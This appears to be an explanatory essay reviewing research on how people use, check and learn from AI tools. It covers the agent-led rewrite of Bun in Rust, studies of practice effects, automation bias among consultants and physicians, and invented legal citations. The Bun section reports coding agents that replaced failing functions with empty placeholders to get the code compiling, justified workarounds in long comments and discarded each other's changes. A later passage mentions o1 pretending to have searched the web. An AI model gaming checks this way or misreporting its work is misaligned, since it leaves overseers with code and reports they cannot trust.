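Sumner started with the specification. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which is implicit in Zig but explicit in Rust. Other agents criticized both documents, and Sumner read them too. He had agents translate code only after that, starting with three of the 1,448 files.

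The full run went wrong within two minutes. Agents sharing one copy of the project were running commands that set aside or discarded each other's changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work across four copies. Later, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In each case he changed the instructions that produced the bad code instead of repairing the code by hand.

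He used separate agents to write and review code. Two reviewers checked each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer caught code that would have released the same piece of memory twice, although it had compiled without errors and looked plausible.

The final check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. A full run made over a million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. When all the files passed, Sumner confirmed that every test had actually run.

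Even so, 19 known faults got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the translation put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves that check out of the version that users receive, so the program failed for them even though it worked for developers.

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, though nobody can check this. The eleven days also exclude the 11 rounds of security review that followed. But the result is in real use. Claude Code runs on Bun, and in July 2026 Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy on his computer. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic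 engineering".

The task suited agents extremely well because the old program was a nearly complete specification of the new one, and a machine could check most of the work. Few jobs have either advantage, and people rarely write up failed attempts.

### Can we tell tool skill and domain expertise apart?

Some of what Sumner did was clearly tool skill. He knew that agents can overwrite each other's work, and that a reviewer who hasn't seen the author's reasoning is more likely to find faults. Some of it was domain expertise, such as knowing that memory errors caused the crashes. He chose to translate everything at once because he had built Bun's first version by translating another program and remembered what had worked. The guide for the agents needed both, because writing it required knowing the code, and an expert who didn't know how agents fail might not have thought to write one.

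When two abilities work together like this, their separate contributions may not have a definite size. Suppose graders give an average mark of 50 to people with neither ability, 60 to people with only one, and 85 to people with both. Each ability adds 10 points by itself, but together they add 35. The extra 15 points come from having both, and no statistical method can determine how much of that is due to expertise and how much to skill with the tool.

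Researchers can at least estimate the four averages by giving the same legal work to lawyers and to people without legal training, including people in each group who are good with AI and people who are bad with it. They would have to measure legal expertise and skill with AI beforehand, using tests that don't depend on how the work turns out. None of these studies did that. Riedl and Weidmann come closest to showing that the two abilities differ, but they used quiz questions, where the user doesn't have to decide what to ask. Anthropic observed real work but rated both abilities as one. The two are probably easiest to separate in tasks like deciding when to start a new conversation, which requires no knowledge of law or accounting. They are probably hardest to separate in checking an answer, which requires knowing both what the model tends to get wrong and what the right answer would look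 like.

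## Does practice make people better, and does the skill survive new models?

Practice improves some kinds of judgment far more than others, so how much people learn from using AI tools may depend on the kind of judgment the tools require. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying people such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure, but they agreed on two conditions. The same signs must tend to precede the same outcomes, and the person needs plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, whereas public information doesn't help traders predict a share price because the price already reflects it.

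A situation can have stable patterns and still involve luck. Poker players improve with practice even though good bets often lose, so the randomness in a language model's answers doesn't make learning impossible.

Code that a programmer can test immediately comes close to meeting both conditions. The programmer asks for a function, runs the tests and sees any error within seconds. After a few weeks, she may recognize the kind of request that produces broken code. But people learn only about what the feedback measures. The developers in METR's first trial could quickly find out whether their code worked, but nothing showed them how long the task would have taken without AI, and they misjudged their speed.

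Now suppose the office manager uses AI to write a strategy memo on whether her firm should open a second warehouse. The director says it reads well. If the warehouse loses money two years later, a recession may be the cause, and nobody will trace the loss to a weak argument in the memo. The only quick feedback she gets is about style, which the AI handles well, so she may learn to trust it for the wrong reason. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments whose feedback teaches false lessons. Their example is an early 20th-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

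Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but some skills in using AI tools are simpler. A user can learn from a colleague to start a new conversation when the old one goes wrong. Practice matters more for judgments that people can't put into words, such as sensing that a fluent answer lacks substance.

### Six months of using Claude

*Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), looked for signs of learning by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. It used conversations from one week in February 2026. Claude assessed success by answering set questions about anonymized transcripts, the same method as in the January 2026 edition.

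On a simple comparison of averages, longer-term users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. But the two groups also brought different tasks. Requests about AI research, startup fundraising and revising manuscripts came from people who had been using Claude longest on average, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or party food ideas. If some of those tasks succeed more often regardless of who asks, part of the gap reflects the choice of task. Anthropic's second estimate therefore compared people only with others doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, then combined the results across tasks, which reduced the gap to about 3 points.

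The third estimate also adjusted for the model people used, their country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, and the gap rose again to about 4 points. An adjustment can widen a gap if it corrects for a disadvantage of the group that is ahead. For example, longer-term users bring more work to Claude, and if work conversations fail more often than personal ones on the same subject, a comparison that ignores this will understate how well those users do.

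Anthropic also reports a "10% higher success rate" for longer-term users. This is the unadjusted gap of 5 percentage points expressed in relative terms, not a larger effect. The two figures imply that newer users succeeded in roughly half of their conversations, since a rise from 50 to 55 percent is 5 percentage points, or 10 percent of 50.

The Decoder took the adjusted gap to mean that getting good results is "a skill that improves with practice". Anthropic favors this explanation but acknowledges two others.

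Early adopters may have been better at using AI tools from the start. Many were programmers or other technical people. Adjusting for the task doesn't remove differences in expertise, because a banker and a student can both ask for help valuing a company.

The third possibility is that people who got poor results quit. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and half in 40 percent, for an average of 50 percent. Nobody improves, but two thirds of the weaker half quit within six months. The people who remain average 55 percent, 5 points higher than the original group, the same gap Anthropic found.

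Time since signing up is also a crude measure of practice. Someone who joined a year ago and used Claude twice counts as experienced, while someone who joined last month after three years with ChatGPT counts as new. Errors like these would tend to shrink the measured effect of practice, so the true effect could also be larger than 4 points.

### Following the same people over time

Tracking the same users over time would help researchers test both rival explanations. A programmer in February is usually still a programmer in August, so her occupation can't explain a change in her success rate. Researchers could also check whether the people who left had been doing badly.

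They still wouldn't isolate the effect of practice, because the models improve over the same months. Suppose people who joined in February do 8 points better in August than when they started, and people who join in August start out 6 points better than the February group did. The better model may then account for 6 of the 8 points and practice for 2. That holds only if the two groups are alike when they join, but Anthropic's data suggest that later arrivals are more casual users. If they are also less skilled, the model must have contributed more than 6 points and practice less than 2.

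Anthropic's June 2026 edition linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to a few weeks of their usage, but didn't follow their success over time. In the survey, 68 percent said they learned more with AI, but that is self-reported and isn't specifically about learning to use Claude. One analysis uses time since signing up as a stand-in for enthusiasm because it separates early adopters from late ones. This is much the same as the early-adopter explanation for the March result.

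*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed individual employees of the company. Their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, but the increase combines any effect of practice with the effect of better tools.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) has better data on individuals, from a different chatbot. It followed 11,905 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, judging by sentence length, but the share of completed tasks rose by only 0 to 2 percent.

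The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks, but they already did so in their earliest conversations. Copilot's users as a group also changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier. Comparing heavy and light users at a single moment could easily have given the impression that practice had made the heavy users better.

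The Copilot result doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, because Anthropic compared users by when they joined, not by how much they used the product. But the result does make it less likely that learning accounts for all 4 points.

Hicke and Tomlinson could plausibly have missed some improvement. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and two people who labeled a sample by hand agreed with each other only 62 percent of the time. In public chat logs that they labeled the same way, conversations often counted as incomplete because the user typed something like "Hi" and never set a task. Early in the study, about 62 percent of Copilot requests were simple factual lookups, which leave little room for skill. People who use an agent for difficult work every day may learn much more.

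In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) also found that habits form early. They studied 7,955 users of a free site that offered GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". Regular users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new wording. The fitted curves imply that by the 20th conversation, the average regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four ways of asking. Most of the variety in wording appeared in the first five conversations.

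Users also didn't move toward a common prompting style, as they might have if experience taught everyone the same best way to ask. Zhu and colleagues think weak feedback is part of the reason. A mediocre prompt usually gets an acceptable answer, so the user has no sign that a better answer was available. This is the same problem as with the memo, but here it affects ordinary requests.

But the study measured wording rather than results, and it excluded any background material that people pasted in. It would therefore miss the improvement of someone who kept typing "please" but got much better at choosing which documents to include.

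### What happens when the model changes

When GPT-4 became available on the site, 246 people with established habits on GPT-3.5 tried it. In their first few conversations with it, their wording differed from their old habits about as much as a beginner's early attempts differ from one another. So a new model can get people experimenting again, at least those curious enough to try it.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani and co-authors ran two experiments to test whether changing prompts improves the results from OpenAI's image generators. They randomly assigned people to the older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. Each person had up to 25 minutes to write at least 10 prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. In the first experiment, people tried to copy a picture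 as closely as possible, and software measured the similarity. In the second, they designed a logo for an invented organization, such as a family brewery in Vermont.

People with DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks and wrote prompts about a quarter longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. Let *Q*(model, prompts) be the average quality, where the second number shows which model people had when they wrote the prompts. Then

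gain from the model = *Q*(3, 2) − *Q*(2, 2)

gain from changed prompts = *Q*(3, 3) − *Q*(3, 2)

and the two add up to the whole difference between the groups.

| | Copying a picture (2023) | Designing a logo (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Advantage of DALL-E 3 over DALL-E 2 | 0.19 SD | 0.57 SD |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% |
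| Change in the advantage with automatic rewriting | −58% | +3% (consistent with no change) |

Copying a picture meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly. People see the target beside each attempt, get the result quickly, and use the same model throughout. They apparently learned something useful about DALL-E 3 in less than half an hour, with no training. That knowledge was specific to DALL-E 3, because their prompts did no better on DALL-E 2 than prompts people had written for DALL-E 2.

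With logos, people lengthened their prompts just as much but gained little. Feedback may again explain the difference, since a designer can't see how far a logo is from the ideal one. Jahani and co-authors conclude that changing prompts matters much more for tasks with a fixed target.

The contrast between 48 and 7 percent exaggerates the difference, though, because the newer model helped far more with logos. The changed prompts improved the copies by about 0.09 standard deviations and the logos by about 0.04. The reported *p*-values imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.17 for the copies and −0.01 to 0.09 for the logos, so the true effect could be the same for both. The logo scores came from a language model that compared pairs of images, and people the researchers asked to compare them often disagreed about which was better.

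Nobody in either experiment switched from one model to the other. The researchers measured how much people would lose by reusing old prompts, but not how quickly someone with months of DALL-E 2 experience would adapt. The old prompts produced better pictures on the new model, so people who reused them would still have gotten part of the improvement.

The automatic rewriting was supposed to supply some of the skill that users lacked. When users were copying pictures, it removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (with an interval from 40 to 76), often because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target. The rewritten prompts still beat the older model. MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the first experiment, describes the result as a 58 percent drop in performance, but the figure is the share of the advantage that was lost. In the logo experiment, where extra detail could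 do less harm, rewriting made no clear difference. Built-in instructions can help, as they did with Hua and colleagues' medical chatbots, but they have to suit what the user is trying to do.

### Which skills expire

Set phrases seem the part of prompting most likely to stop working with new models. A survey by more than 40 researchers covered hundreds of prompting techniques, according to The Decoder's *Massive "Prompt Report" uncovers the weird world of prompting large language models*. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports, showed that small changes in the prompt can dramatically change the same model's results, as can changes in how researchers score the answers. A trick that seems to work well in one test may therefore do nothing in the next, even with the same model.

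Users can't easily tell from experience which tricks work. Suppose a phrase raises the share of good answers from 70 to 75 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual standard of evidence, a user would need about 1,250 requests with the phrase and as many without it, and the model would probably change before they finished. If attaching a missing document raised the share from 40 to 80 percent, about 20 requests of each kind would give the same chance of detecting it. So ordinary practice can teach people what makes a big difference, but it also leaves them with habits that may have no effect.

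A skill is more likely to last if it supplies something that a better model would still lack. A model can't use the fact that the director will decide on Friday, or cares more about flexibility than price, unless somebody writes it down. Agents that can search a firm's files may find last year's amendment letter by themselves, which makes attaching documents less important, but somebody still has to explain what the summary is for. David Holtz, one of Jahani's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters in the picture experiment were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. His remark is consistent with clear description carrying over between tools, but it is about two image generators and doesn't test whether the skill lasts across several generations of models.

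Comparing each statement in a summary with the clause it cites will work as a check whichever model wrote the summary. Knowing which mistakes to expect is less likely to stay useful as models change. Willison's warning that o1 would pretend to have searched the web was useful in December 2024, but a user who still checks mainly for that mistake may overlook the ones that current models make.

These are still mostly arguments. To test them directly, researchers could recruit people with months of experience on an old model and similar people with none, then give both groups the same new model and the same work. If the experienced group did better on the first day, some of its skill had survived, though that would matter little if the gap disappeared within a week.

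Knowledge of which tasks to give the AI probably goes out of date fastest, and practice does little to correct it. If the manager delegates something the model can't do, she may see the failure and learn from it. But if she avoids a task because a model failed at it last year, she gets no feedback and may keep doing by hand what the current model would do well. The settled habits that Hicke and Tomlinson found make this more likely. The simplest remedy is to save a few tasks that earlier models failed and try them again whenever a new model comes out.

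## Who notices when the AI is wrong?

People can learn from an AI's mistakes only if they notice them. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), researchers designed a business case that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 solved the case less often than colleagues without it.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in a journal in 2026, reports on an experiment with 758 consultants, about 7 percent of BCG's non-managerial consulting staff. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of prompt engineering in videos and documents. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the top fifth earned a mention to their supervisors and the bottom 5 percent lost a credit that counted toward their bonus.

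About half of them developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They did 18 tasks, from listing ten ideas to drafting a press release, and pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do these well from simple prompts. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They got a spreadsheet that looked complete, along with interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed what the numbers meant, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when it had all the files.

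| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brands: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brands: coherence, 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 raised quality by about 30 percent and got people to the last task more than 20 minutes sooner. On the brand case, it lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points, though most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right. If GPT-4 turned no wrong answers into right ones, about one in six of the consultants who would otherwise have been right got the case wrong because of it. The proportion could be higher, because GPT-4 may also have corrected a few people's wrong answers.

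The experiment can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers used only one such case and revised it over several pretests to make sure GPT-4 would need human guidance. But it does show that a bad answer can be hard to recognize from how well it is argued. Among people who recommended the wrong brand, those with AI wrote memos that scored about 1.5 points higher for coherence than those written without it.

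### Why the overview didn't help

On the shoe tasks, the overview group did slightly better than the group with GPT-4 alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations in quality. The difference was statistically significant, but borderline when footwear design experts regraded the work. On the brand case, the overview group did about 11 points worse, with an implied 95 percent interval from about 1 point better to 22 points worse. So it is unclear whether the overview did harm, but it very probably gave no substantial protection.

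The simplest explanation is that the training taught the wrong skill for the case. An overview of prompt engineering mostly helps people specify a task and steer the model, but the brand case required them to check the model's conclusion against the interviews. Better prompts may even have made the wrong answer more persuasive.

The overview may also have made people trust GPT-4 more. People who had it finished the brand case almost five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, possibly because they read the interviews less carefully. But they may just have worked more efficiently, and the paper's main text doesn't test any of these explanations. The overview didn't make people faster in general, since those who had it took about four minutes longer on the shoe tasks than those with GPT-4 alone.

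### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A longer course could cover the tool's weaknesses as well as its uses. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran two trials with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

The first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured the benefit of GPT-4o. Its 58 physicians had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But the physicians did better than the AI in 31 percent of cases, according to the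 university, LUMS. Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the harm from bad advice. All 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half of them the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Physicians who were given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

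That average includes three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with an error. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

Everyone in both physician trials had been trained, as in METR's first trial, so neither physician trial measures the effect of training. In the first, training added nothing if untrained physicians with GPT-4o would also have averaged 71 percent, and 21 points if they would have averaged 50 percent. The second shows that training didn't fully protect physicians from errors, but not how much untrained physicians would have lost, which might have been 5 points or 30.

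Even people close to the research get this wrong. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), an abstract for a talk, credits the 27.5-point gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention". The result is also hard to compare with the trial by Goh and colleagues, where physicians without such a course gained only 2 points from GPT-4. Physicians without AI averaged about 43 percent in Pakistan, while the median in the earlier trial was 74 percent, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. The two trials also used different models.

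Qazi's group has since tested a change to the software. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied those ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

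This suggests that other models can notice some of an AI's errors. But the researchers inserted these errors deliberately, and they may be easier for other models to spot than errors those models would make themselves. If all the models share a mistake, the light could be green when it should be red.

### Does expertise help people catch errors?

Expertise helps people notice when the AI is wrong, but even experienced specialists often follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, both the least and the most experienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8 percent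 right and the most experienced 45.5 percent.

Sources might help doctors because they can check what the AI bases its answer on. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered each question, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

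In 48 instances, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 instances when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign physicians to see convincing or unconvincing sources. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have read the sources more generously. But all of them looked at the evidence, so the problem wasn't simply laziness.

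Some errors take much more knowledge to catch than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. People caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission, even though those rules were on every screen.

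Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve the results. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked. But if people don't understand why a figure is wrong, paying them to find the error may not help much.

### Are skeptics better at checking?

Fewer than half of Beck and colleagues' participants (1,230 people) had answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

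Whether skepticism improves accuracy depends on how common errors are. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the seven tables that counted toward the results had a wrong figure. Suppose a skeptic catches 80 percent of wrong answers but also rejects 30 percent of right ones, while a more trusting person catches 60 percent and rejects 10 percent. With the study's share of errors, the skeptic judges 76 percent of answers correctly and the trusting person 73 percent. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the skeptic's accuracy falls to 71 percent and the trusting person's rises to 87 percent.

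The skeptic still misses fewer errors. If rejecting a right answer adds only a minute of checking, skepticism may be worthwhile for a legal contract or a diagnosis, but it is less useful for a list of party food ideas.

The study also didn't randomly assign attitudes, so skeptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. In a separate experiment, psychologists asked some participants to question every piece of AI advice, but this hardly changed how they used the advice, according to TRR 318, a German research center. Skeptical people may know what to look for or may keep looking for longer, and a general instruction to be careful doesn't give people that knowledge or persistence.

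### Confidence is a poor guide

People often miss an AI's mistakes without knowing it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed a check, and sometimes it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted that evidence.

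The participants were active throughout, so an employer who counted prompts or test runs could easily have concluded that they were supervising the agent well. In interviews before the study, one person described long exchanges spent mostly telling the AI that something hadn't worked and to fix it. The programmers METR studied were similarly mistaken about their own speed.

A small hospital pilot suggests that people can be less likely to edit a draft when it is polished. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a test of AI-written summaries on 100 hospital admissions. Residents (doctors in training) changed a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts. Senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. They may have caught more than the residents because they knew more, but also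 because reviewing the notes was their task.

### Invented cases in court

Checking whether a cited case exists doesn't require the judgment that the brand example did, and a lawyer can do it in a few minutes. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite cases a language model has made up.

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about such filings in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. One early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023), involved a lawyer who had used ChatGPT. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal software vendor Vaquill, counted the US decisions in the database that involved a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10. On October 12, it put the total since the database began at 587, out of 1,492 US entries. Many of the others presumably involve people who represented themselves.

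These figures don't show that lawyers are getting worse at checking. Far more lawyers probably used AI in 2026 than in 2024, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so we can't calculate an error rate. The database also excludes mistakes that lawyers caught before filing and those that no court noticed.

The count also doesn't record how long the lawyers had practiced, so we can't tell from it whether senior lawyers are more careful than junior ones. But everyone in it has legal training and knows how to look up a case, so this kind of error more likely comes from not being in the habit of checking than from not knowing how.

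Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and courses on using AI in legal practice. Some lawyers may also assume that specialist research tools are safe because they draw on real legal documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of these tools' answers. Newer versions may do better, but lawyers still need to check the answers.

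Seeing an invented case may teach people to check citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they verified citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The link could also run the other way, because students who check more will find more invented cases. The ratings were self-reported, and about 82 percent of the students already knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt-of-court proceedings.

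### Do people check less when errors are rare?

As models improve, there should be fewer errors to catch. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. One user catches half of the errors and another catches 80 percent.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Missed by someone who catches half | Missed by someone who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 |

With the older model, the better checker prevents 30 more errors than the other checker. With the newer model, she prevents only 6 more, so the same skill makes less difference per answer. Checking also becomes more tedious, because she finds an error in about every 62 answers she reads instead of about every 12.

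Research on other kinds of searching suggests that both people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which the table doesn't account for. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in X-ray reading and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when these were less common, and missed 51.1 percent of them when one cell in ten was cancerous.

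Asking more people to check doesn't necessarily solve this. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' judgments by majority vote at that 10 percent rate, the group missed even more cancerous cells than the average individual did. A majority vote misses any cell that most of the voters miss. A firm would do better to investigate whenever any reviewer objects, though it would also have to deal with more false alarms.

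The students were looking at cells, and they knew how common the cancerous ones were. Checking an AI's argument for a hidden mistake is a different task. The evidence on AI is thinner and more mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, one user reported no longer examining the AI's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, it made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's habits, and errors remained common afterwards. None of these studies followed people through months of work with a model that was nearly always right.

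A better model can still reduce missed errors even if people check its work less carefully. Suppose the better checker in the table relaxes and catches only half of the 20 remaining errors. She then misses 10 instead of 4, but she missed 20 with the older model. If she stopped checking altogether, she would miss as many as she did with the older model and save the time she had spent checking.

That holds only if she gives the AI the same amount of work. If she gives it 5,000 questions instead of 1,000, there will again be 100 errors, and catching half of them leaves 50. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice or do more damage. A doctor who checks less because the AI rarely confuses two common rashes could miss a cancer that it overlooks.

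One way to keep people alert is to put more errors in the material they practice on. Epping and colleagues tried this on an app where people label medical images for prizes. Of the unlabeled images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. The app also mixed in images with known answers to give people feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of those feedback images were cancerous than when only 20 percent were.

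*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) suggests something similar for offices, where employers could plant random errors in AI output and reward the workers who find them. This would keep people alert and show managers which errors their staff miss, which they can't tell from how confident the staff are or how polished the finished work looks. Managers would have to keep a list of the planted errors, though, and before the document went out, remove any that nobody had caught.

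## Does relying on AI stop people gaining the expertise to direct it?

A contracts lawyer who spots a promise to cover unlimited losses probably learned to do so by reading many contracts as a junior. Juniors can now hand that reading to an AI. They may finish their work sooner but never learn to recognize such a clause, and in ten years their firm could have nobody able to check the AI's summaries.

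Relying on AI can stop people gaining the expertise to direct it only if they learn less from a task when AI helps, the loss builds up over years, and the missing knowledge is something they need for directing AI. Experiments have mostly tested the first condition. Researchers let some people use AI, then test everyone without it. If *U*ₐ is the average unaided score of people who had AI earlier and *U*₀ the score of people who didn't, the effect on learning is *U*ₐ − *U*₀. It can be negative even when the access effect is large, because people can hand in excellent work they don't understand.

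Records of ordinary AI use can't settle whether relying on AI stops people gaining expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records mostly show people using expertise they already have. Many of the experts in Anthropic's coding sessions, for example, presumably learned their subjects before these AI tools existed.

### Trials in which people learned little

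Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

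The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, roughly 15 percentage points below the others. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percent, but also calls it 17 percent.) The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, with an implied 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true loss could be slight or very large. In return, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

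The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of the work of checking an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to find faults by running into more errors and fixing them alone. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave BCG consultants data science problems outside their normal work in spring 2024. More than 60 percent of the consultants had never programmed or knew only the basics. Some got GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it for technical problems. Others got a lesson in using Google and programming forums such as Stack Overflow. Among the 487 who finished two 90-minute tasks, those with GPT-4 scored 49 points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. But the two groups did about equally well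 when they later answered five technical questions without AI.

This is weaker evidence of harm than Shen and Tamkin's result, because the GPT-4 users did no worse than people who had struggled through the same problems without it. The questions may also have been a poor measure of what anyone learned. One asked for the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, which people are unlikely to learn by cleaning a dataset. So the experiment shows that people can do much better work without knowing more, but not that GPT-4 prevented them from learning.

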